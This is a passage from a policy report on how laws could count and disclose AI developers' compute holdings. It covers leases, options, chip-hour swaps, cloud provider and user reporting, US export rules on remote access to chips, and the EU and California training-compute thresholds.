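Musk described the arrangement with Anthropic as a 180-day lease, followed by 90 days' notice on either side. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term and "might need it back at some point". SpaceX's prospectus did not mention a six-month lease, according to The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six-month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*.

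The companies then changed the terms several times. Anthropic's prospectus of October 26 describes payments of up to $120.5 billion. The rate is about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, which Anthropic expected in December. Neither side can cancel before initial periods end in January and March 2027. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) calculates that giving notice on those dates would end the contracts in late April and late June. Anthropic would then have paid less than $22 billion for the months from December onward, plus whatever it paid before. No report had appeared by mid-November that either company had given notice.

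While the contracts run, Anthropic decides what the chips do. The site's roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents equalled 1.5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, so it alone could take a developer over a 1% threshold. SpaceX's right to recall the chips works like an option on them. A 60-day rule copied from securities law would never count that right, because SpaceX has to give 90 days' notice. A six-month rule would already have counted part of it in December 2026, since SpaceX could have some of the chips back by late April. The same chips would then appear in both companies' reports. That is acceptable if each company reports which chips it is using and which it could recall, but officials would have to remove the duplicates before calculating shares of a world total.

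*Anthropic's compute week*, a newsletter by sensemaker, reports that Musk also claimed a right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. The paragraph in SpaceX's prospectus mentions only the 90 days' notice, so it is unclear whether the contract includes such a clause. If it does, SpaceX may be able to decide alone whether Anthropic has done harm, and might not have to wait 90 days. A regulator would want to know about such a clause, but counting the chips as SpaceX's because of it would be misleading while Anthropic is running them.

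### AMD and Meta: one firm gigawatt, five possible ones

In February 2026 the chip maker AMD announced that Meta would install up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's Instinct AI chips. AMD (2026) reported in an SEC filing that it had given Meta a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. Meta's binding commitment covers only the first gigawatt. Under the announced terms, the first part of the warrant takes effect when AMD has shipped that gigawatt, and the rest follows in stages as Meta's purchases grow to 6 gigawatts.

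At the 1.4 kilowatts per chip used earlier for a whole site, one gigawatt is enough for about 714,000 H100s, and six gigawatts for 4.3 million. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the figures in H100-equivalents should be higher. Adding the firm gigawatt to the 2.3 million that Meta owned at the end of 2025 would give at least three million, and adding all six would give at least 6.6 million.

The warrant gives Meta no control over any chips, but it makes Meta more likely to buy the other five gigawatts, because the shares are in effect a rebate that grows with Meta's purchases. The shares equal roughly a tenth of AMD's existing stock, and Hudson Labs lists AMD's market value at about $700 billion. A regulator estimating how much of the agreement Meta will use should therefore ask to see the warrant as well as the purchase contract.

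If AMD's whole warrant to Meta took effect, Meta would have a right to about 9% of AMD and would have to report it under section 13(d) of the Securities Exchange Act. That section would not require Meta to report the chips that had earned it the shares.

### Contracts on the price of a chip-hour

Derivatives can be based on the price of a chip-hour, which is the use of one chip for one hour. In a swap, one side pays a fixed price and the other pays the market price, and they usually settle the difference in cash. Silicon Data, a market data company, began publishing an index of H100 rental prices in 2025. Ornn, a start-up, has offered cash-settled swaps based on its own index. These swaps are private contracts, so it is hard to know how large the market is.

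Suppose a developer plans to rent 10,000 H100s for all of next year, which comes to 87.6 million chip-hours. It buys a swap on those hours at $2 each. If the average price rises to $2.60, the other side pays it about $53 million. If the price falls to $1.60, the developer pays about $35 million. Either way, its rent after the swap comes to about $175 million, if it rents at the average price. But the developer still has to find 10,000 chips, and the swap won't help if every provider has sold out.

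The swap should therefore add nothing to the developer's holding, although the British rule for shares would count it in full, as 10,000 chips. A dealer can't keep chip-hours for its client as a bank keeps shares, because unused hours are lost.

However, the dealer could protect itself by reserving real chips for next year. It would then have to use or resell that computing power, and the developer would be an obvious buyer. The dealer should report the reservation as its own. If the two companies have an understanding that the developer will get the chips, the chips should count toward the developer's holding, even if the swap's terms call for settlement in cash.

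Contracts that settle by delivery should count as reserved capacity, because the buyer receives actual chip-hours. A company that controls much of the rental supply could buy large cash-settled swaps, keep its own chips off the market and profit when the price rose. A market regulator would need to see both the swaps and the chips to notice this, but the risk does not justify adding the swaps to a count of chips.

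### Four ways to count one developer

A law could count only delivered capacity, or everything the developer will be able to use within a window of, say, 180 days. It could instead count the full contract, including every option, or count firm commitments in full and weight each option by the chance that the developer will use it. The window adapts the American 60-day rule for shares and the weighting adapts the British treatment of share options, so applying either to chips is an extrapolation.

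The table applies all four rules to a hypothetical developer at the end of 2025, when the world's stock was about 20 million H100-equivalents. The developer has an assumed 40% chance of exercising its option.

| What the developer has | Delivered only | Usable within 180 days | Full contract | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 chips, owned and running, pledged to a lender | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
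| 80,000 reserved and running, with 90 days' notice on either side | 80,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| 50,000 on firm order, ready in 45 days | 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 150,000 on a take-or-pay contract, a third each after 5, 11 and 17 months | 0 | 50,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Option on 200,000, delivered a year after the request | 0 | 0 | 200,000 | 80,000 |
| Cash-settled swap on the price of 10,000 chips | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
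| Total, in H100-equivalents | 140,000 | 240,000 | 540,000 | 420,000 |
| Share of 20 million | 0.7% | 1.2% | 2.7% | 2.1% |

The largest total is almost four times the smallest. With a 1% threshold, the developer must disclose unless the law counts only delivered chips.

Counting delivered capacity is the easiest rule to check, because an inspector can visit the chips, but it gives no advance notice. It also needs a definition of delivery. For most chips, Epoch AI uses the date the chip maker books the revenue, which can be when the hardware reaches a company that assembles servers.

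The total depends heavily on the length of the window. At 60 days, it would be 190,000, just under the threshold. The wording also matters more than it does for shares, because an investor who exercises a share option usually gets the shares within days, while this developer could exercise its option tomorrow and wait a year for the chips. If the law counted chips under any option the developer could exercise within 180 days, rather than only chips it could use by then, the total would rise to 440,000.

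A fixed threshold is easier to combine with a window than a percentage threshold, because the window rule compares the chips that the developer will have in six months with the world's stock today. If the stock triples in a year, it grows to about 34.6 million in six months, and 240,000 chips are then 0.69% of it. By that calculation the developer is only keeping pace with everyone else. To account for this growth, the rule would need a forecast of the whole stock.

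Counting the full contract avoids forecasts but exaggerates the holding. It would treat all 6 gigawatts of the AMD–Meta agreement as Meta's, and a company could appear to have a very large holding because of options it never used. Companies' options may also overlap, since a provider could offer several customers the same future expansion.

The 40% is a guess, so weighting may be less accurate than it sounds. If the developer put the chance at 10%, it would report 360,000. Traders can work out the weight of a share option from market prices, but a private option on an unbuilt data centre has no public price. The developer knows most about its own plans, but it would have a reason to guess low.

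The best trigger is probably the number of chips a developer will have within six months, with later deliveries and options listed separately by date. The hypothetical developer would report 240,000 chips within six months, another 100,000 on firm order for later delivery, and an option on 200,000. Officials could then decide how much weight to give each figure. The rule should keep counting the 80,000 reserved chips until the provider takes them back. Otherwise, a developer could drop below the threshold by arranging for the provider to give notice and later withdraw it.

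### Partners, investors and affiliates

Many developers spread their chips and contracts over several companies. A parent that holds most of a subsidiary's votes can usually direct all of the subsidiary's chips, so the rule should count all of them toward the parent's total, not just a proportional share. The rule could take its test for control from US merger notification rules, which treat a company as controlling another if it has at least half the voting shares or a contractual power to appoint at least half the directors.

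That test would miss companies that exist only to finance equipment. In October 2026 Anthropic's suppliers and lenders arranged a $63 billion deal of this kind, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which summarises a report in Fortune. Banks and the investment firm Blackstone will finance a new company, which will buy chips from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic from 2027. The new company will own the chips but will not decide how they are used, and Anthropic need not own any part of it. The chips would count toward Anthropic's holding only if the law attributed chips to whoever directs their use.

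If Anthropic stopped paying, the equipment could go to another customer. Broadcom would cover part of any shortfall if the equipment were sold. Andrew Giudici of KBRA, a ratings agency, says Broadcom's Google-designed chips are harder to lease again than Nvidia's because fewer customers can use them. A default might therefore add a large block of chips to the holdings of one of Anthropic's competitors, and the rule should treat that transfer as an acquisition.

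In joint ventures where each partner can block the other, neither has control alone. Equinix, a data centre company, says that decisions in its ventures generally require the consent of both sides. If such a venture ran AI chips, a strict test of control could leave the chips out of everyone's total. It would be safer to have each partner report the whole venture and name the other, so that officials could count it once.

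Minority investors are a different matter. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, but its stake cannot exceed 12%, its shares carry no votes, and it has no board seat. It has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $15 billion in stages, as Anthropic reaches set amounts of computing capacity. That gives Amazon some influence over how fast Anthropic grows, but not over what Anthropic computes. Adding the two companies' holdings together would also count many chips twice. For example, Amazon owned the chips at its Indiana campus at the end of 2025, while Anthropic used most or all of them.

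The law might still borrow the idea of a group from section 13(d). If two developers with 120,000 chips each agreed to train a model together, they would be counted as holding 240,000. But the definition would have to exclude ordinary supply contracts, or most of the industry would count as a single holder. Microsoft rents computing power to Anthropic and OpenAI, Amazon rents it to Anthropic, and SpaceX rents it to Anthropic and Google, which also supplies Anthropic.

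### What company accounts already show

Accountants have to answer some of the same questions. Under the US lease standard, a contract contains a lease if the customer controls a particular asset, meaning that the customer gets nearly all the benefit from the asset and decides how to use it. A contract for a cluster dedicated to one developer may qualify, but one for general cloud capacity usually does not, because the provider can choose which machines to use.

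The customer puts a lease on its balance sheet when the asset becomes available. Options to extend the lease count only if the customer is "reasonably certain" to use them, so accountants either include an option in full or leave it out. The lease stops counting once both sides can leave without a significant penalty. If the Colossus contracts are leases, they would stop counting soon after their initial periods end.

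In the notes to their accounts, companies describe large leases that have not yet begun. On May 31, 2026, Oracle had $260 billion of these, nearly all for data centres, with terms of 15 to 19 years. Most start by the company's 2029 financial year. Alphabet, Google's parent, had $85.2 billion at the end of June. Investors can learn from the notes that a company is expanding years in advance, but the notes mostly concern buildings, so readers have to guess how many chips will go inside.

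Commitments to buy cloud services appear separately. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion to $265.6 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, but that figure excludes equipment leases, such as those with Broadcom. Estimates of Anthropic's total differ widely partly because they include different things. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* took its figure from a confidential draft of the prospectus in September. Tom's Hardware later added up the named deals and got $782 to $807 billion, mixing minimums, caps and estimates. New contracts account for much of the increase to $900.9 billion.

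Rental prices vary so much that none of these sums can be reliably converted into a number of chips. The $3.1 billion a month that Anthropic may pay SpaceX would rent about 2.1 million H100-equivalents at $2 an hour each, or half that many at $4.

Private companies publish much less. OpenAI has filed confidentially for a stock market listing, so outsiders learn about many of its commitments from its suppliers. For example, its option with Cerebras is public because Cerebras, a listed company, had to explain where its future revenue would come from.

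## Who should report computing power rented from a cloud provider?

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use. A disclosure law could require a report from the cloud provider that owns the chips, from the customer that uses them, or from both. If the law assigns reporting to whoever controls the chips, the customer should report, because a customer with reserved capacity decides what the chips compute. But the provider installed the chips and sends the bills, so its records are easier to check.

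### One provider and three customers

Suppose a cloud provider owns 300,000 H100-equivalents, and the law requires a report from anyone with 100,000 or more. The provider uses 50,000 for its own models. It rents 120,000 to customer A, 90,000 to customer B and 40,000 to customer C. C is a reseller, a company that rents computing power to rent it out again, and B rents all of C's share. B therefore uses 130,000 H100-equivalents, although the provider's records list only 90,000 under B's name.

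| Who must report | Reports that officials receive | Sum of the reports | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner only | Provider: 300,000 | 300,000 | Nobody learns who uses the chips |
| User only | A: 120,000; B: 130,000 | 250,000 | The provider's own 50,000 are missing |
| Both | Provider: 300,000; A: 120,000; B: 130,000 | 550,000 | 250,000 chips appear twice |

If owners report, officials get the correct total, which they need to calculate anyone's share. Few companies would have to report, because ownership is so concentrated. But A would not appear in the reports, even though it could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about 28 days at the 35% utilisation assumed earlier.

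User reporting would reveal A's and B's chips but miss the provider's own 50,000, which fall below the threshold. It could easily miss more. If C ran its chips itself, B would have 90,000 and C 40,000, so neither would report, and officials would learn about only 120,000 of the 300,000. Officials would also have trouble checking the figures, because no other company knows B's total.

If both owners and users report, the sum is nearly twice the number of chips that exist. Anyone who took 550,000 as the total would put A's share at 22% when it is really 40%. Officials can avoid this by calculating the total from the owners' reports alone and using the users' reports to see who controls which chips. If the provider also had to list its customers, officials could compare the two sets of reports. B would report 130,000 chips, while the provider would list 90,000 for B. The 40,000 it listed for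 C would explain the difference.

Many data centre operators only host servers that belong to their tenants, and may have assumed that export controls did not concern them, according to lawyers writing for Mondaq (2026). These hosts know how much electricity their sites use but may not know who rents time on the chips. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those figures would show how much computing power had entered Malaysia, but not who was using it.

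### What a provider can see

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that companies renting out AI chips take on duties similar to those of banks, which must establish who their customers are and who owns them, and report transactions that look like crime. The US government would work with the industry to set a threshold of compute, and would update it as technology changed, so that the checks covered only developers of the most advanced models. Providers would keep records on customers above the threshold and report high-risk ones. The government would need staff who could run the scheme, and other countries would need similar rules, or customers could move to a provider abroad.

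Egan and Heim saw two advantages of this scheme over controls on chip sales. A cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a seller can't easily take back a chip it has shipped. A provider can also limit how much computing power a customer gets, so a government could permit small amounts and stop large ones. The scheme would also be useful for early warning, because a provider would notice if an unknown customer suddenly wanted tens of thousands of chips.

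In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) expanded the idea, giving providers a general role as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. They write that a provider can secure its customers' AI systems against theft, keep records, verify what customers tell the government, and enforce rules by refusing service. A disclosure law mainly needs providers to keep records.

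They argue that providers can learn two important things from information they mostly have already, without looking at anything confidential. One is how much compute a customer has used. To bill customer A, the provider has to record how many chips A had, of which type, and for how long. If A had 120,000 H100s for 30 days, it could have done at most 3.1 × 10^26 operations at 16-bit precision. At 35% utilisation, it would have done about 1.1 × 10^26. The provider can therefore calculate an upper limit from billing records, but needs data on how busy the chips were for a closer estimate.

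A cloud provider can often tell from network traffic and power use whether a customer is training a model or running inference. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks while they exchange data in a regular pattern, whereas inference usually rises and falls with the number of people asking questions. A customer that wanted to hide a training run could try to disguise the pattern.

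A provider normally does not see the customer's code, its training data or the finished model, so it can't tell what a model is for or whether it is dangerous. It also can't see what the customer rents elsewhere. A developer that splits a project among three providers might look like a medium-sized customer to each, and a reseller's customers may not appear in the provider's records.

Companies put valuable secrets on rented machines, so Heim, Fist and colleagues would protect privacy mainly by relying on the technical and billing information that providers already collect and by concentrating on the largest workloads. If a government wanted more detail, hardware with built-in security features might let a customer prove a fact about a job, such as the number of operations, without revealing the code. These tools would need more development before a law could depend on them.

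A holding threshold would intrude less than a training threshold. To report a customer's capacity, the provider only has to look up how many chips the contract covers, not work out what the customer did with them.

### The customer-identification rule of January 2024

The US government has tried to make cloud providers identify their customers. In January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 because foreign hackers were renting American servers to carry out attacks. President Biden's 2023 order added a requirement to report foreign customers who train powerful AI models. The Commerce Department combined the two requirements in a rule proposed on January 29, 2024, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*.

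Each US cloud provider would have had to write a customer-identification programme and certify it to the Department every year. It would have collected a foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and verified the customer's identity. For companies, it would also have had to identify the beneficial owners, meaning people with substantial control or at least 25% of the ownership. Providers would have had to make sure their foreign resellers ran similar programmes.

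The AI part would have required a provider to report within 15 days if a deal with a foreign customer could lead to training a large model that might help with cyberattacks. The Department left the technical definition of such a model for later.

The proposal would have worked poorly as a record of who holds compute. The identity checks had no minimum size, so they would have covered a foreign student with one rented server. The reports covered only foreign customers, so OpenAI's use of Microsoft's machines would not have appeared in them. A foreign company with 200,000 rented chips would not have triggered an AI report if it used them all for inference.

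The Department had not adopted the rule when Biden left office, and the rule appears to have remained a proposal. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order, which had called for the AI reports. He did not revoke his own 2021 order, so the identity checks kept their legal basis.

The Department has since imposed customer checks through export licences. Under a rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on January 15, a buyer in China that receives certain chips under licence must have rigorous procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely.

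### The remote access rule of November 2026

Since October 2023, US export rules have restricted the sale of advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, even if the chips go to another country. The 2023 rule did not specify whether a Malaysian data centre that rents its chips to a Chinese company has bought them "for" that company. Many companies assumed it had not. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced US chips, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this largely to data centres that rented computing power to China.

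The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on November 19. Companies must obey it while BIS collects comments, which it will do until January 19, 2027. The rule uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, as the Trump administration prefers. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. According to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, told The Next Web that this had never happened before in the fellow's experience.

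The rule mostly requires licences, not reports. But to license rented computing power, officials must decide whose it is, and they would have to make the same decision under a disclosure law.

An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", or will do so. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in question:

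aggregate TPP = number of chips × TPP of each chip (for chips of one type)

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the threshold. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips or 223 of its B300s also exceed it. The 758 H100s would have cost about $24 million at 2025 prices.

At 35% utilisation, 758 H100s would need about 12 years to do 10^26 operations. They could do 4 × 10^24 operations, the estimate given earlier for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, in about six months. The threshold seems low enough to catch a serious Chinese developer well before it could train one of the largest models. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau never enforced and has now formally repealed, would have let each customer import more than twice that much computing power every year without a licence.

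Only the capacity that restricted companies receive counts towards the threshold. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could rent 757 of them to Chinese customers without crossing it. The wording also seems to apply the threshold to each data centre's total, not to each customer's. Ten Chinese companies renting 100 H100s each at one site would together exceed it. But one Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers, 7,000 in all, without putting any provider over the threshold, and only that company would know the total.

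The rule adds up the computing power of sites that work together. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), "linked data centers" are separate sites that a physical or digital network joins into one pool of resources. Suppose an operator rents 300 H100s to Chinese companies at each of three sites. Each site provides about 4.7 million TPP, well below the threshold, but the three together provide 14.2 million. If the sites share their workloads, the exporter needs a licence. Biden's 2023 order would have counted each building separately, and the reporting rule proposed in 2024 required fast data centre networking. The new test has no minimum network speed, at least as the law firms describe it, so an operator can't avoid it by using slower links.

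National Law Review points out that the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported the chips in them. A Chinese company could still rent an American cluster without triggering this control. The proposed customer-identification rule would have covered that case.

### When rented chips count as the customer's

The Bureau also reinterpreted the phrase "for an entity" in its 2023 rule. It explains in the rule's introduction that chips are "for" a restricted company if that company bought them, directly or indirectly, or is the main remote user of the data centre, meaning it has more than 50% of the total compute. The Bureau maintains that the phrase has always had this meaning.

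The 50% test and the 12 million TPP threshold cover different cases. If a Chinese company rents 400 of the 600 H100s at a small site, it uses about 6.3 million TPP, which is below the threshold. But it is renting two-thirds of the site's capacity, so the 2023 control applies. If it rents 1,000 of the 10,000 H100s at a larger site, it has only a tenth of the capacity but uses 15.8 million TPP, so the new control applies.

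The 50% test would be a poor way to count holdings for disclosure. In the example of the three customers, A rents 40% of the provider's chips, so the test would not treat A as the main user even though A runs 120,000 chips. Yet a start-up that rented an entire site with 50 chips would count as the main user. A test based on the number of chips would avoid both results.

The new control depends on who ultimately benefits from the computing, not only on who signs the contract, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). If a Singaporean company rents chips and uses them to train a model for a Chinese one, the Bureau treats the rental as access "for" the Chinese company. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes the same result for a customer that supplies finished models to a restricted company.

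Disclosure rules would go too far if they counted every company that benefits from computing power as a holder, because one cluster would then have thousands of holders. A bank that pays to use a developer's chatbot benefits from the developer's chips but has no say over what else they are used for. A contract to train a particular model is harder to classify, because the client may decide what the chips work on for months.

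A company can also come under the rule after its chips have arrived, because the Bureau treats a change to a restricted use as a new transfer even if the chips don't move. The owner or operator then needs authorisation, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Data centres that already provided a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to get a licence if they want to continue. The Bureau did not define "significant volume", though A&O Shearman thinks it may be reasonable to read it as more than 12 million TPP.

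### A data centre that will not name its customers

An exporter breaks the rule only if it knows where the computing power is going, and in US export law knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable. This knowledge requirement would normally give sellers a reason not to ask, so the Bureau expected exporters to obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks. The checks must show whether people or companies in the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the customers.

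If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the Bureau presumes that the exporter knows about a restricted use. The exporter must then resolve the doubt before shipping. A data centre that keeps its customer list secret may therefore lose its supply of chips, and an exporter that doesn't ask takes on the legal risk.

The exporter must be able to hand over these records, but the Bureau does not receive them automatically. Officials can therefore get information about particular data centres, but not an overall picture of who rents what.

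One of the rule's two reporting duties comes with its exemption for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content for users of online shops and social media. A data centre can provide restricted companies with any amount of computing power if they use it only for these systems and the exporter files a report with the Bureau. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the definition of these systems excludes those that generate new content.

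This exemption depends on the customer's purpose, which is the hardest thing for a provider to see. Recommender systems also need training, so a provider may not be able to tell one from a language model by the pattern of activity on the chips. A customer could also switch the same chips from one use to another overnight. The Bureau will therefore have to rely heavily on what the customer tells the data centre.

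The other duty concerns Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips there, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. Exporters using this exemption must file monthly reports naming the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, and the type, quantity and TPP of the chips. Officials could add up these reports to see how much computing power each American company was accumulating in the five countries through purchases. It is unclear, however, whether a developer that rents the chips from the recipient would appear as an end user.

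### Resellers and the Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company that was a major customer of Nvidia, faces allegations that it helped provide restricted chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating the company for suspected smuggling before the Justice Department took over the case in late 2025. On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List of companies that exporters may not supply without a licence.

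Whether or not the allegations are true, Nvidia's sales records would show that the chips went to a company in Singapore, but not who used them. Requiring owners to report their total computing power would have told officials how much Megaspeed owned, but still wouldn't have identified the users. For that, officials would have needed a list of Megaspeed's customers and some way to check it.

The new presumption would help if a company in this position refused to identify its customers. It would help less if the company gave a false answer, because a seller that receives a plausible list has little reason to doubt it. An ownership check can also miss a reseller that has no Chinese owners but rents most of its capacity to Chinese companies. *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, therefore warns that suppliers and operators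 may need to know their customers' customers.

Nvidia has introduced some checks of its own. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* reports that it told data centre operators in November that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. That matches the Bureau's 50% test but would not keep a large site below 12 million TPP. Nvidia also plans to make some overseas cloud providers verify where their chips are, according to Lau and colleagues. This could expose chips smuggled out of a building, but a chip rented to a distant user would pass the check because it never moves.

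### Objections to the rule, and replies

Companies still have time to file formal comments, and the most detailed criticism so far comes from law firms that advise them. WilmerHale doubts that the Bureau has the legal authority for everything in the rule. The Bureau used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. It took that position in 2009 and repeated it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Bureau also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to cloud services, which suggests it thought it needed new powers. The House passed the bill in January 2026, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, but it has not become law.

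The Bureau responds that the rule logically extends existing controls. The rule still regulates exports and transfers of chips, and considers the computing service only in deciding whether those need a licence. The argument is fairly good for new shipments, since export law has long taken the buyer's intended use into account. It is weaker for chips that a data centre already has, because a court would have to accept that a chip can be transferred without changing hands or moving.

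Another complaint is that the Bureau changed the rules after the fact. It advises companies that violated its reading of the 2023 rule to report themselves. National Law Review predicts that many companies will be surprised to learn that the prohibition has existed all along. The Bureau points out that the rule always included the words "for an entity". Even so, a company that rented out chips in 2024 could reasonably have relied on the Bureau's published advice about cloud computing. A disclosure law could avoid this dispute by defining rented capacity clearly from the start.

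The practical objections concern information and cost. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that existing contracts may not entitle an operator to the information it now needs from its customers. Holland & Knight expects a significant new burden throughout the supply chain. Existing data centres must obtain a licence within 90 days, which leaves little time if a customer refuses to reopen a long-term contract.

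WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, but one ten times higher would allow a training run of 10^25 operations in about 44 days. Above 10^25 operations, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk and imposes extra duties on its developer. A government that wants to prevent runs of that size has good reason to choose a low threshold, though it could accept a higher one if it only wanted reports.

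According to VOA, China's foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security too far and breaking an understanding between the two countries. Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule, saying it closed a loophole that China had exploited for years.

### Dividing the duty between owner and user

A disclosure law could borrow parts of the export rule, though this would be a new use for them. The best arrangement is probably to require reports from both the provider and the user, with each reporting what it knows best. The provider would report how many chips it owns, how many it uses itself and how many it rents to each large customer. The user would report the total computing power it uses across all its providers and name those providers.

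The threshold for listing customers should be much lower than the threshold for reporting as a user. In the earlier example, a listing threshold of 10,000 chips would put A, B and C on the provider's list. At 100,000, only A would be on it, and officials would have no independent evidence of B's 130,000 chips. A low listing threshold would also help officials identify a developer that rents 90,000 chips from each of two providers, since they could find its name on both lists.

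The presumption of knowledge could become a rule for resellers. C would have to tell the provider, or the government in confidence, which customers use its 40,000 chips. If it refused, the law would treat C as the user of all of them. This would be a mild penalty for a small reseller, but a reseller with 150,000 chips would have to file a report as a major holder and answer questions about what it was doing with them. Resellers could still give false answers, so the law would need penalties for doing so and some right to audit provider records.

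Requiring both reports would also help with companies outside a government's reach. If an American developer rents chips from a provider in Norway that has no duty to report to Washington, the developer still has to include those chips in its total. If a foreign developer rents chips in Virginia, the American provider has to list that developer. When both the developer and the provider are foreign, neither duty applies. The United States could still make reporting a condition of selling American chips to the provider, as it now does with customer checks, but it would lose that leverage over a provider that bought Chinese chips.

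## When must work that builds toward a threshold be disclosed?

A developer must know which computing work counts toward a threshold and when its duty to report begins. These are separate matters, since a developer could count every operation but report only when the model goes on sale, or give a year's notice based on a count that omits half the work. The EU's AI Act and SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, have different rules on both. Both laws count the computing work that goes into one model, not the chips a company gathers, so a threshold based on chip holdings needs its own timing rule.

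### What the EU counts

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 operations. Its developer then has extra duties to assess and reduce risks. The European Commission can change the threshold as technology develops. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count the operations. They aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

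As a general rule, developers should count all the compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This includes pre-training and fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower material. It also includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material written by another model, unless that data is public. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the developer must count the compute used to generate all 100, including the discarded ones, because it needed them to find the ten. A developer that merges the weights of older models into a new one also counts the compute used to build the older models.

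Work that only taught the staff something does not count toward the threshold. The Commission's examples are failed experiments in making synthetic data and research that leads to better training methods. By the same logic, a developer can leave out a training run that it abandons entirely. If the developer restarts the run from a saved copy of the model, the work up to that copy counts because it went into the final model. This largely settles one of the questions Ball and Ramakrishnan raised about failed runs, at least in Europe.

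Computing used for safety tests doesn't count either, nor does computing used for the separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning, in which a model improves from feedback on its own attempts. Ordinary inference is excluded because answering users adds nothing to a model's abilities, but inference that produces private training data is counted.

Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10^24 operations on pre-training, 1.2 × 10^24 on private synthetic data and 1.5 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning. Its total at release is 9.7 × 10^24, just under the 10^25 threshold. Six months later, it improves the model with another 5 × 10^23 operations. The Commission treats a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model, even after release, so the total rises to 1.02 × 10^25 and crosses the threshold. If only pre-training counted, the total would still be 7 × 10^24.

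Estimates need only be accurate to within 30%, so a developer that honestly estimates 9.7 × 10^24 might have used as much as 1.26 × 10^25. With any estimate above about 7.7 × 10^24, actual use could have crossed the threshold. The Commission would not see an estimate below the threshold, because the developer would file nothing.

The most important exclusion is for distillation, in which developers use a large model to train a smaller one and need not count the compute that trained the large model. For example, a company could train a model with 4 × 10^25 operations, keep it in-house, and use it to train a smaller model that it sells. If generating the training data and training the smaller model together took 6 × 10^24 operations, the smaller model would be well under the threshold. Whether the company would have to report the large model depends on how the Act treats models that are not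 sold.

### What California counts

SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the law, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. The codified definitions on Counsel Stack, a legal database, have the same wording. The law doesn't mention the other kinds of work that the Commission discusses.

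| Kind of work | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the same developer | Counts, even after release | Counts |
| Private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Public synthetic data | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Exploratory experiments and abandoned runs | Do not count if only the staff learned from them | Not mentioned |
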